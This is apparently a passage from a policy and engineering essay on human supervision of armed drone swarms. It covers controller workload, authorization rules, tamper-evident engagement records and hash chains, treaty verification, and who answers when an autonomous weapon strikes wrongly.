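According to ZME Science, a commander's overload often came from having to create new tactics or reassign tasks, rather than from the number of robots. That fits the queue, where a controller's load depends on the decisions that reach him. No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well one person judges attack requests from a group of real aircraft. Newer work mostly simulates the aircraft and discusses the controller only in theory.

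### What makes supervision meaningful

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe software in which learned models propose actions and fixed rules check them. Instead of using people as pilots, they want the human to set the mission's intent and limits, deal with exceptions and give authorizations, while the aircraft handle their own movement and coordination. They argue that nobody controlling a large team can choose every route, prevent every collision and repair every radio link before the situation changes. They cite the overload in OFFSET and DARPA's CODE trials in support.

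This works well as a way to fly aircraft, although the evidence comes only from simulation. A run counted as a success if at least half the team reached its objective. Between two versions of the software, successes rose from 56 to 70 percent of runs, but runs with a collision also rose, from about 2 to 4 percent, because the software could trade safe distance for other goals. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and want to make keeping a safe distance a hard rule. They do not report how well a human supervisor judged.

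The design still has the human approve consequential actions. If an attack is a consequential action, relieving the controller of piloting does not reduce the number of attack requests he has to decide on. It may increase that number, because one person can now control more aircraft and they will find more targets. To reduce it, he has to approve more in advance.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, doubts that a human role defined in this way guarantees much. His report for a Dutch research project on drone swarms is mainly about disaster response, but the problem is similar. He argues that the people in the loop must be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. Software has already filtered, combined and ranked what an operator sees on the screen. Drawing on earlier work, Longo says effective oversight requires real power to change the outcome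 and access to the relevant facts. A supervisor without these becomes a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

He accepts that a swarm may navigate, map and search within set bounds without a person steering every drone, so he and Grosvenor largely agree about flying. They disagree about whether a person who set the bounds an hour earlier has exercised judgment over the attack that follows.

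Governments have argued for years about whether a person must exercise control at the moment of engagement or can do so earlier. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the U.S. delegation told the UN weapons talks that the human role extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not only at the moment of engagement. In 2025 the chair of the talks was still asking whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The U.S. delegation rejected "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article.

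*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an earlier American statement to the UN experts' group, in which the delegation said that an operator who is only "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system" exercises little, if any, judgment. The delegation used this example to argue that judgment matters more than control and that automation can help carry out that judgment. By this reasoning, requiring one approval per strike doesn't ensure that the controller exercises judgment. Broad approvals have the same problem, because a controller can approve an area and a period just as reflexively as a single target.

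Reflexive approval is hard to detect afterward. Suppose the software is right about 90 of 100 targets. A controller who approves all 100 authorizes ten wrong attacks, while one who catches half the mistakes and refuses nothing else authorizes five. Their approval rates, 100 and 95 percent, are almost the same. A force could learn much more by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the controller catches.

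*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The effect is plausible, but a 12-person experiment can't show that it is systematic. For the air-defence radar in an open field, a controller can reasonably make all his judgments beforehand. For T3, the truck beside an occupied house, Longo's conditions look like the right test. Setting the limits earlier isn't enough unless the controller can also see the house shortly before the strike and still stop it.

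### Ways to reduce the load

Approving several targets at once saves the controller work without making each judgment less thorough only when the targets share facts that he can check once. If he groups requests in threes and still gives each target 20 seconds, he is just as busy as before, and the average time with four aircraft rises from 60 seconds to 180. If he spends 30 seconds on the whole group, the average falls to 45 seconds, but each target gets only 10. Suppose instead that the three targets are trucks in one convoy, and that half of each judgment concerns the convoy as a whole. The group then takes 40 seconds, and he is busy 44 percent of the time instead of 67. The average time is 72 seconds, slightly longer than the original 60, so he gains spare capacity but not speed. If the approval goes to a pool of aircraft, he has more pairings of aircraft and target to consider, which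 may use up the saving.

Limiting the rate of requests addresses the cause more directly. At 20 seconds per request, the 70 percent rule allows about two requests a minute for the whole group, regardless of how many aircraft send them. Eight aircraft that each send one request every four minutes create the same workload as four that each send one every two minutes. The limit works only if the software drops the weaker requests, because requests held aboard the aircraft become just as outdated as those waiting on the controller's display. Reports of civilians or surrender should be exempt, since the limit would otherwise delay the messages most likely to prevent a wrongful attack.

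Software should enforce this limit rather than advise the controller on managing workload. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, participants who received warnings of busy periods and advice on avoiding them performed worst in the busier sessions. They kept asking for delays to fix problems that might arise in ten minutes, and neglected the aircraft that needed attention now. Longo discusses some newer systems that estimate an operator's mental state from brain activity or heart rate and give the machines more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded. That may be sensible for navigation, but for attacks it would remove human judgment when the most targets await a decision, so signs of overload should instead slow the authorization requests.

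Two controllers can decide requests faster if they share one queue. With four aircraft each, they would face the usual average delay of 60 seconds. If they drew requests from all eight aircraft in one queue, the average would be 36 seconds, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. But both would then have to follow eight aircraft, and each aircraft would have to accept permissions from either controller without letting both decide on the same target. Some forces might prefer to have both people approve each attack. This would not shorten the queue, because each would still judge every request, and it would catch few mistakes if both relied on the same wrong label on the same display.

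The Lieber Institute article calls for minimum review protocols, and a minimum viewing time would at least stop a controller from rushing his reviews. More requests would then run out of time, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens to them. One option is the 30-second veto from the experiment, in which the weapon fires unless the controller objects in time. In the four-aircraft queue, about 61 percent of requests take longer than 30 seconds. A controller who skipped requests for attacks that had already gone ahead would do somewhat better, but many attacks would still happen before he had looked at them. Letting the veto period lapse does not authorize an attack unless an earlier order had already permitted it. Cummings and Mitchell doubt that this kind of automation is feasible for weapons.

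The alternative is to refuse every request that runs out of time. If one controller's eight aircraft send four requests a minute and he can judge only three, at least a quarter will lapse. A lapsed request may concern a mortar firing on friendly troops, which is a reason to sort requests by urgency instead of by arrival. An enemy could also scatter decoys to fill the queue. And if commanders treat a lapsed request as the controller's failure, he will learn to press "approve" just before time runs out.

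Refusal by default is still the better rule, mainly because of how people behave when overloaded. One overloaded participant in the experiment concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a danger zone. Concentrating on fewer aircraft worked better, but it is safe only if the aircraft the controller is ignoring hold their fire.

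## What is recorded for each aircraft, and who answers for an error?

When an aircraft fires while the controller is not paying attention to it, someone has to find out why. A single log for the whole group may show that the controller approved target T2 at 10:04 and that T2 exploded at 10:19, but not which aircraft held the approval, what that aircraft had detected of T2, or whether it had received a withdrawal. The US directive calls for auditable technology, but that does not settle which data each aircraft should store.

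### The fields of an engagement record

No public standard appears to define such a record for a group of armed aircraft. The fields below are based on the ways an authorization can fail.

| Field | What the aircraft stores | What an investigator can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The aircraft, its weapons, and the controller and station in charge | Whose orders the aircraft was following |
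| Software | Version, settings and target-recognition model | Which program to test again |
| Orders | Text, number and signature of each authorization and withdrawal; times sent and received; whether the software accepted it | Whether the aircraft held a valid permission |
| Reassignments | What moved the target to this aircraft, and under which order | Whether a person chose this pairing of aircraft and target |
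| Sensor evidence | The images used, when a camera took them and on which aircraft | What the software had to go on |
| Link | Last message from each sender; signal and noise levels | Whether a message was late, and perhaps whether jamming delayed it |
| Clock | Each comparison with the station's clock | How far to trust the times |
| Release | Result of each final check, time of release, any abort order, time of impact | Which check passed when it should have failed |

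Two aircraft with the same software version can run different settings or a differently trained model, so the version number alone does not identify the software. Blycha and colleagues would register each system together with the state of its model and tie the weapon's legal review to that state. An investigator could then check whether the lawyers had reviewed the software that fired the weapon. Their design also links every stored decision to the orders that applied when the software made it. This matters for an aircraft that was out of contact, since it could not have followed an order it had not yet received.

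The sensor field has to show where each image came from, or an image that A4 copied from A2 will look like a second observation. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, every vehicle's task includes a chain of references back to the raw observations and to the supervisor who authorized the task.

The ground station also needs to record what the display showed, when the controller opened each report and what he pressed, because the data stored on A3 can't show that its warning appeared behind another window.

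### Two weapons at T1

Suppose T1 is a hardened radar site that may need two weapons. At 10:04 the controller permits A1 to attack it (order 51) and permits A2 to follow with a second weapon from 10:06:30 (order 52). He plans to withdraw order 52 if the first weapon is enough. It is enough, but A2 fires anyway. Neither weapon accepts orders after release.

| Entry | A1 | A2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Version 4.2 | Version 4.2 |
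| Permission | Order 51, received 10:04:01 | Order 52, received 10:04:02 |
| Last own image before release | 10:06:09, radar intact | 10:06:39, smoke over the site |
| Release | 10:06:10 | 10:06:40 |
| Impact | 10:06:25 | 10:06:55 |
| Withdrawal | None | Order 53, sent 10:06:30, received 10:06:47 |
| Link | Normal | No messages between 10:06:29 and 10:06:47 |

This record suggests that a late message was the cause. The controller withdrew permission ten seconds before A2 fired, but the withdrawal arrived seven seconds after the shot. Different times for order 53 would suggest a different cause, even though the same two weapons hit the same target.

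| Cause | Order 53 sent | Order 53 received | A2 fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late message | 10:06:30 | 10:06:47 | 10:06:40 |
| Software fault | 10:06:30 | 10:06:31 | 10:06:40 |
| Controller's error | 10:06:44 | 10:06:45 | 10:06:40 |

If the software was at fault, the record also helps engineers find the cause. If A2 rejected order 53 as a duplicate, they should look at how it numbers orders. If A2 accepted the order and still fired, the final check before release failed. They can then feed the same messages to version 4.2 in a laboratory and see whether it fires again.

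The label "controller's error" is provisional. If A1's report of the hit reached the display at 10:06:28, the controller took 16 seconds to respond, which may mean that he was overloaded rather than careless. The case against him is stronger if the station's record shows that he saw the report at once and sent the withdrawal to A4 by mistake.

A2 fired because the message to stop it came late, but the form of the order may be an earlier cause. Order 52 let A2 fire unless a message stopped it, so whoever chose that form made it possible for any break in the link to lead to a needless attack. If the order had required a fresh approval for the second weapon, the same break would have kept A2 from firing.

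The US directive's list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch quotes in its 2023 review, is longer and includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and faulty interaction between people and machines. A ridge and a jammer can both cause an 18-second gap in messages, but a jammer usually raises the noise level at the receiver, so A2 should log the noise level as well as missing messages.

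### Clocks, gaps and lost aircraft

A2 timed both its release and the arrival of order 53 on its own clock, so the release certainly came first, even if that clock was an hour wrong. Comparing A2's times with the station's is less reliable. If A2's clock was 12 seconds fast, A2 really fired at 10:06:28, two seconds before the controller sent the withdrawal. The cause would then be the controller's timing, not the link.

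The station can measure the difference by exchanging messages with A2. Suppose it sends one at 10:00:00.0 by its own clock. A2 logs the arrival at 10:00:03.2 and answers at 10:00:03.3, and the answer reaches the station at 10:00:00.7. No message can arrive before it is sent, so the outgoing message shows that A2's clock is at most 3.2 seconds ahead, and the answer shows that it is at least 2.6 seconds ahead. An investigator who subtracts 2.9 seconds from A2's times will be off by at most 0.3 seconds, as long as the clock has not drifted since. If A1's times carry the same uncertainty, she can tell which aircraft fired first only when the corrected release times are more than 0.6 seconds apart.

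Messages can also establish the order of events without a clock. If A2 logged A1's report of the hit and then released its own weapon, A1's weapon must have landed before that release.

An enemy may shoot A2 down and destroy the recorder with it. Entries about orders and releases need only a few hundred bytes each, so A2 should send copies of them to A1 and the station at once. Video should stay aboard, because at 4 megabits per second it amounts to 1.8 gigabytes an hour, which is too much for a weak link. If A2 is out of contact when it goes down, the record of its last minutes may be lost for good. Enemy soldiers may also find the recorder, so A2 should encrypt its records with a key that cannot decrypt them, and the matching key should stay at base.

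A blank in a record can mean that nothing happened, that the recorder failed or that someone deleted an entry. If A2 writes a numbered entry every second, even just "no messages", a blank can't mean that nothing happened, but it still doesn't show what is missing. A force that cannot produce A2's record should not be able to use the gap to clear itself, let alone to convict the controller.

### Chained hashes

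Some people may have reason to change a record. In the case above, changing the recorded arrival time of order 53 from 10:06:31 to 10:06:47 would make a software fault look like a late message, which would suit the company that wrote the software.

A hash, which is a short number calculated from data, makes such a change detectable. Altering even one character of the data almost certainly produces a different hash. In a chained log, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of the third entry is h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3), and the hash of the fourth is h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4). Anyone who edits the third entry changes h₃, and therefore h₄ and every later hash.

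Even with the chain, someone with access to the whole log could edit the entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. A2 should therefore send its latest hash to A1 and the station as it flies, so that a forger would have to change all those copies too. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so sending one per second takes only about 115 kilobytes an hour.

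The software under investigation should not be able to edit the log either. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for software that defends computer networks, requires that investigators be able to reconstruct every decision from a store that the software cannot rewrite. On an aircraft, the store could be a separate recorder that only accepts new entries.

A hash chain proves that nobody changed an entry after it was recorded, but not that the entry was correct. If A2's camera software labeled a bus as a truck, the wrong label would still pass the hash check.

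### Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes

Sealed records could also let outsiders check how a state uses its weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed this on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. They had in mind a treaty under which a human being must select every target and decide on every attack. Inspectors could hardly prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, because a new program or a software switch might add one. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore verify human control of particular attacks afterward:

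1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes might come from physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that runs from just before the selection of the target to the command to attack.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of that part together with the time of the command.
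4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the aircraft, which also logs the moment of firing and a hash of the aircraft's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body regularly collect the hashes and times. If they suspect an illegal attack, they ask the state for its record and compare it with the hash.

If a person ordered the attack, the command time must be earlier than the firing time. The console's hash on the aircraft also shows that the two were in contact.

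The scheme assumes one command per attack, so it would be less reliable for a group of aircraft. If the controller permits three strikes with one press, the console could send the same hash to all four aircraft, and a human command might then appear to cover all eight weapons. A version for groups would need a separate identifier for each permitted release, tied to one aircraft and one target, and would also have to log withdrawals of permission. Otherwise A2's attack on the radar would pass the test, because a person had commanded it before A2 fired.

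Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, since someone might lend his key to a colleague. The boxes also could not distinguish a considered decision from a reflexive press.

They assumed that states would take part only if the scheme revealed strictly limited information and wasn't too expensive. They wrote that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would find only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but the database would also hold the time of every attack, so the thief could learn how many attacks a state had carried out and when. The treaty body could instead store one hash of each record and its time together, which would hide the times but not the number of attacks. Registering every remotely operated weapon would also reveal the size of a state's fleet.

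A single hash also makes it hard to disclose part of a record, because it can be used to verify only the whole. A state that wanted to prove who gave an order would also have to hand over its video, which could reveal how good its cameras are. It could avoid this by hashing the video, the orders and the location separately and then sealing the list of hashes.

The cost could be tolerable for a few hundred jets, though the paper gives no estimate. It would be much harder to justify for thousands of cheap strike drones, especially since each would destroy its glass box along with the target. Inspectors would also miss any weapon that a state had never declared. Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* relies on site inspections and national intelligence to uncover programs large enough to threaten another country, but smaller programs might well go undetected.

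No treaty body exists to hold the hashes, and diplomats at the UN talks have weakened the language on records. A July 2026 draft from the UN experts would have required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report omitted all four terms. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, but through internal mechanisms, so each state would examine itself.

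### Debugging, discipline or evidence?

Engineers, commanders and courts need different things from a log. Engineers want as much data as possible, including near misses in which nobody fired. A commander considering discipline wants to know whether the controller followed orders. A court has to know who has handled the record since the attack, and the accused must be able to challenge that record.

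These uses can conflict. If controllers expect to be punished based on the log, they may learn to make it look good, for example by keeping each image open for the required ten seconds while thinking about something else. Longo warns that expecting a later review affects how operators behave, and that traceability rules may "merely demonstrate control on paper" without supporting anyone's judgment.

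Aviation offers a partial solution. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally holds a safety investigation, which can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate accident investigation for legal and public purposes. Investigators could handle an unauthorized attack the same way. Both inquiries would receive the orders, times and images, but what the controller told the safety investigators in confidence would stay out of any disciplinary case.

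Each aircraft's records should be designed to hold up as evidence in court. Engineers can use such records too, whereas a debugging log may lack tamper-evident seals or overwrite itself after a day. Human memory is a poor substitute for recorded data. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

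### The responsibility gap

Even a complete record may leave nobody who fully deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow made the best-known case for it in 2007. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for each death. In his view, when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who did not choose the target and may have warned that the weapon could err. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who could not predict or control the weapon's choice. Blaming the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer punishment.

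The argument rests on a common view of blame. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, lists three conditions for it: the person was free to decide, knew the circumstances, and was able to act as intended. The legal argument concerns intent, which war crimes usually require. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's argument that, because no individual acts with the necessary intent, autonomous weapons need a regime of state responsibility, which she calls "war torts".

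Suppose the controller permits A1 to attack T1, which stands near a farm. He accepts the risk because A1 carries a small weapon. The group's software then wrongly registers A1 as broken down and reassigns T1 to A2, which carries a heavier weapon. No display shows the change. Nine seconds later A2 fires, and the blast kills two farm workers.

The controller decided on an attack, but not on this one, and the engineers who wrote the function that reassigns targets had never heard of the farm. It is therefore hard to find anyone guilty of murder. Even if no one is criminally guilty, a person or institution can still answer for the error by accepting discipline, paying compensation, or explaining what happened and fixing the cause.

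### Commanders, states and developers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander answers for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Strictly applied, the doctrine does not cover what happened at the farm, because A2 is not a person and cannot commit a crime. But the commander may answer for his own conduct. If the records of two earlier missions showed wrong reassignments and he sent the group out again with the same software, he was at least negligent.

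Gubrud and Altmann propose a stricter rule for their treaty. A commander without enough information must hold fire, an operator without positive control over the weapon must refuse to use it, and neither may escape responsibility by citing the system's technical limits. The rule would work well if the controller knew that the software could reassign targets without showing him. If nobody had told him, he would have had no reason to refuse, and the rule would make him responsible for a fault he couldn't have discovered.

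State responsibility fits the case better because it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. The farm workers' families would not need to prove which engineer or officer caused the reassignment, but they would still need to show a violation, such as a failure to test the software properly. If the state had taken every feasible precaution, it might owe them nothing. It could pay anyway, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed, without accepting legal liability, to give $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655.

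Compensation is a limited remedy because it may not change anything for the people who wrote or approved the software, and because the state holds the record that the families need. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would also require states to ensure individual accountability, but it does not specify who would be accountable.

Legislators could assign duties to developers in advance. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a policy paper that opposes a ban, recommends legal standards for manufacturers and users that make it possible to allocate responsibility. On this view, the gap is a defect in the rules that better rules can close. *SecODD* shows how detailed such an allocation could be. Under its scheme, investigators identify which safeguard failed and who was in a position to prevent or detect the failure. The organization that uses the software is responsible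 for its operating limits and logs, the vendor for unsafe models and updates, and the infrastructure provider for undelivered evidence.

For A2, the answer under this method depends on the record. The vendor answers if version 4.2 contained the fault when delivered, and the air force answers if it switched on reassignment in untested conditions. Collecting from the vendor may be difficult, though. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about.

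Officials who approve a weapon could also answer for it, but there is little sign that this has been tested in the American review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

Devitt compares weapons with self-driving cars. Under legislation that Australia has considered, the company behind the driving software would be liable for accidents it causes, and a human who took over would be liable for their own errors. By that rule, A2's maker would pay for the farm. Devitt does not think the rule fully applies to weapons, because force in war serves a political purpose, and other countries can judge whether it was legitimate only if specific people are responsible for it. A2's maker can compensate the families, but it had no authority to decide that destroying a radar was worth the danger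 to a farm.

### Signing for the conditions beforehand

Devitt proposes an advance control directive, in which a commander accepts responsibility before launch for what a system may do under defined conditions. She takes the idea from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients decide which treatments doctors may give them once they can no longer choose. A commander similarly cannot decide in the moment if a system acts too fast, too slowly or out of contact.

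To prepare a directive, a team that includes the commander, legal advisers and technical experts runs scenarios in simulation. The team slows down fast events so that people can follow each decision, and speeds up slow ones to keep their interest. The directive describes the system and the conditions it needs, the missions and limits the commander authorizes, and the records the system must keep for later review. It also distinguishes functions the manufacturer designed from behavior the commander authorized.

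For the farm, the outcome depends on what the directive provided about reassignment.

| The directive's rule on reassignment | Who most plausibly answers for A2's attack |
| --- | --- |
| The software may not reassign targets | Whoever built, approved or installed software that did |
| It may, but only to an aircraft with the same weapon | The same people, because the software broke the condition |
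| It may reassign to any aircraft | The commander, if he knew that A2 carried a heavier weapon |
| No rule | The commander and his planners, if they should have foreseen the problem |

A directive establishes in advance who accepted which risk. It can't make an unlawful strike lawful, and it binds a commander morally only if he had the relevant facts. Devitt argues that a commander who was given partial information to suit someone else's agenda did not really decide. If the vendor concealed the reassignment function, a commander who signed the directive did not accept the risk of that function.

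Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they often fail to affect important outcomes, because illness changes quickly and few conversations cover what later happens. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions and that it won't change its mind. That makes A2's behavior easier to predict, but not conditions at the farm, the weather or the enemy's actions. She offers the directive as a framework, without evidence from trials, and does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

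Sometimes competent people test the software, disclose what they know and still miss the fault. A single accident of this kind can fairly be compared to a brake failure, which can kill someone without making anyone a criminal. The comparison is less fair for a whole campaign. If officials accept one wrong reassignment in every 1,000 attacks and plan 5,000 attacks, they should expect about five wrong reassignments. They cannot know where these will happen, but they chose the rate and can answer for that choice, even if nobody intended the deaths at the farm.

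### Blame that falls on the controller

The controller is the easiest person to blame. His name is on the order, the log records the second he pressed the button, and Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would add a video of his hands. Someone may have decided to let software reassign targets in a meeting two years earlier, but the aircraft's records would not show that decision.

Devitt calls someone in this position a "cooked apple", a sane and willing soldier whose role in the system has left him without the freedom, knowledge or ability to make the decision that others blame him for. A bad apple knows the rules and breaks them, and a mad apple has lost the ability to follow them. The term "cooked apple" describes Longo's "moral crumple zone" from the soldier's point of view. His remedy is to assign accountability explicitly to each role in the organization.

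Before blaming the controller for A2's attack, an investigator should check whether he could have prevented it. He needed to know about the reassignment, have time to act before the last abort point, and have a control that would have stopped A2. *SecODD* uses a similar test, under which a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand and override an action within a set time. The controller at the farm did not know about the reassignment because no display showed it to him. A display alone would not have been enough, since A2 fired nine seconds after the reassignment and a single judgment may take 20 seconds. He could have prevented the attack only if A2 had been required to wait for his answer.

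Unfair blame can also make later attacks more dangerous. Devitt suggests that people who can't keep up with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, because they fear blame. A controller who has seen a colleague punished for an attack the colleague couldn't stop may not press the hold-fire button the next time he is unsure. Each engagement record should name who approved the software version, who switched on reassignment, and who authorized the attack, so that responsibility can be judged fairly.
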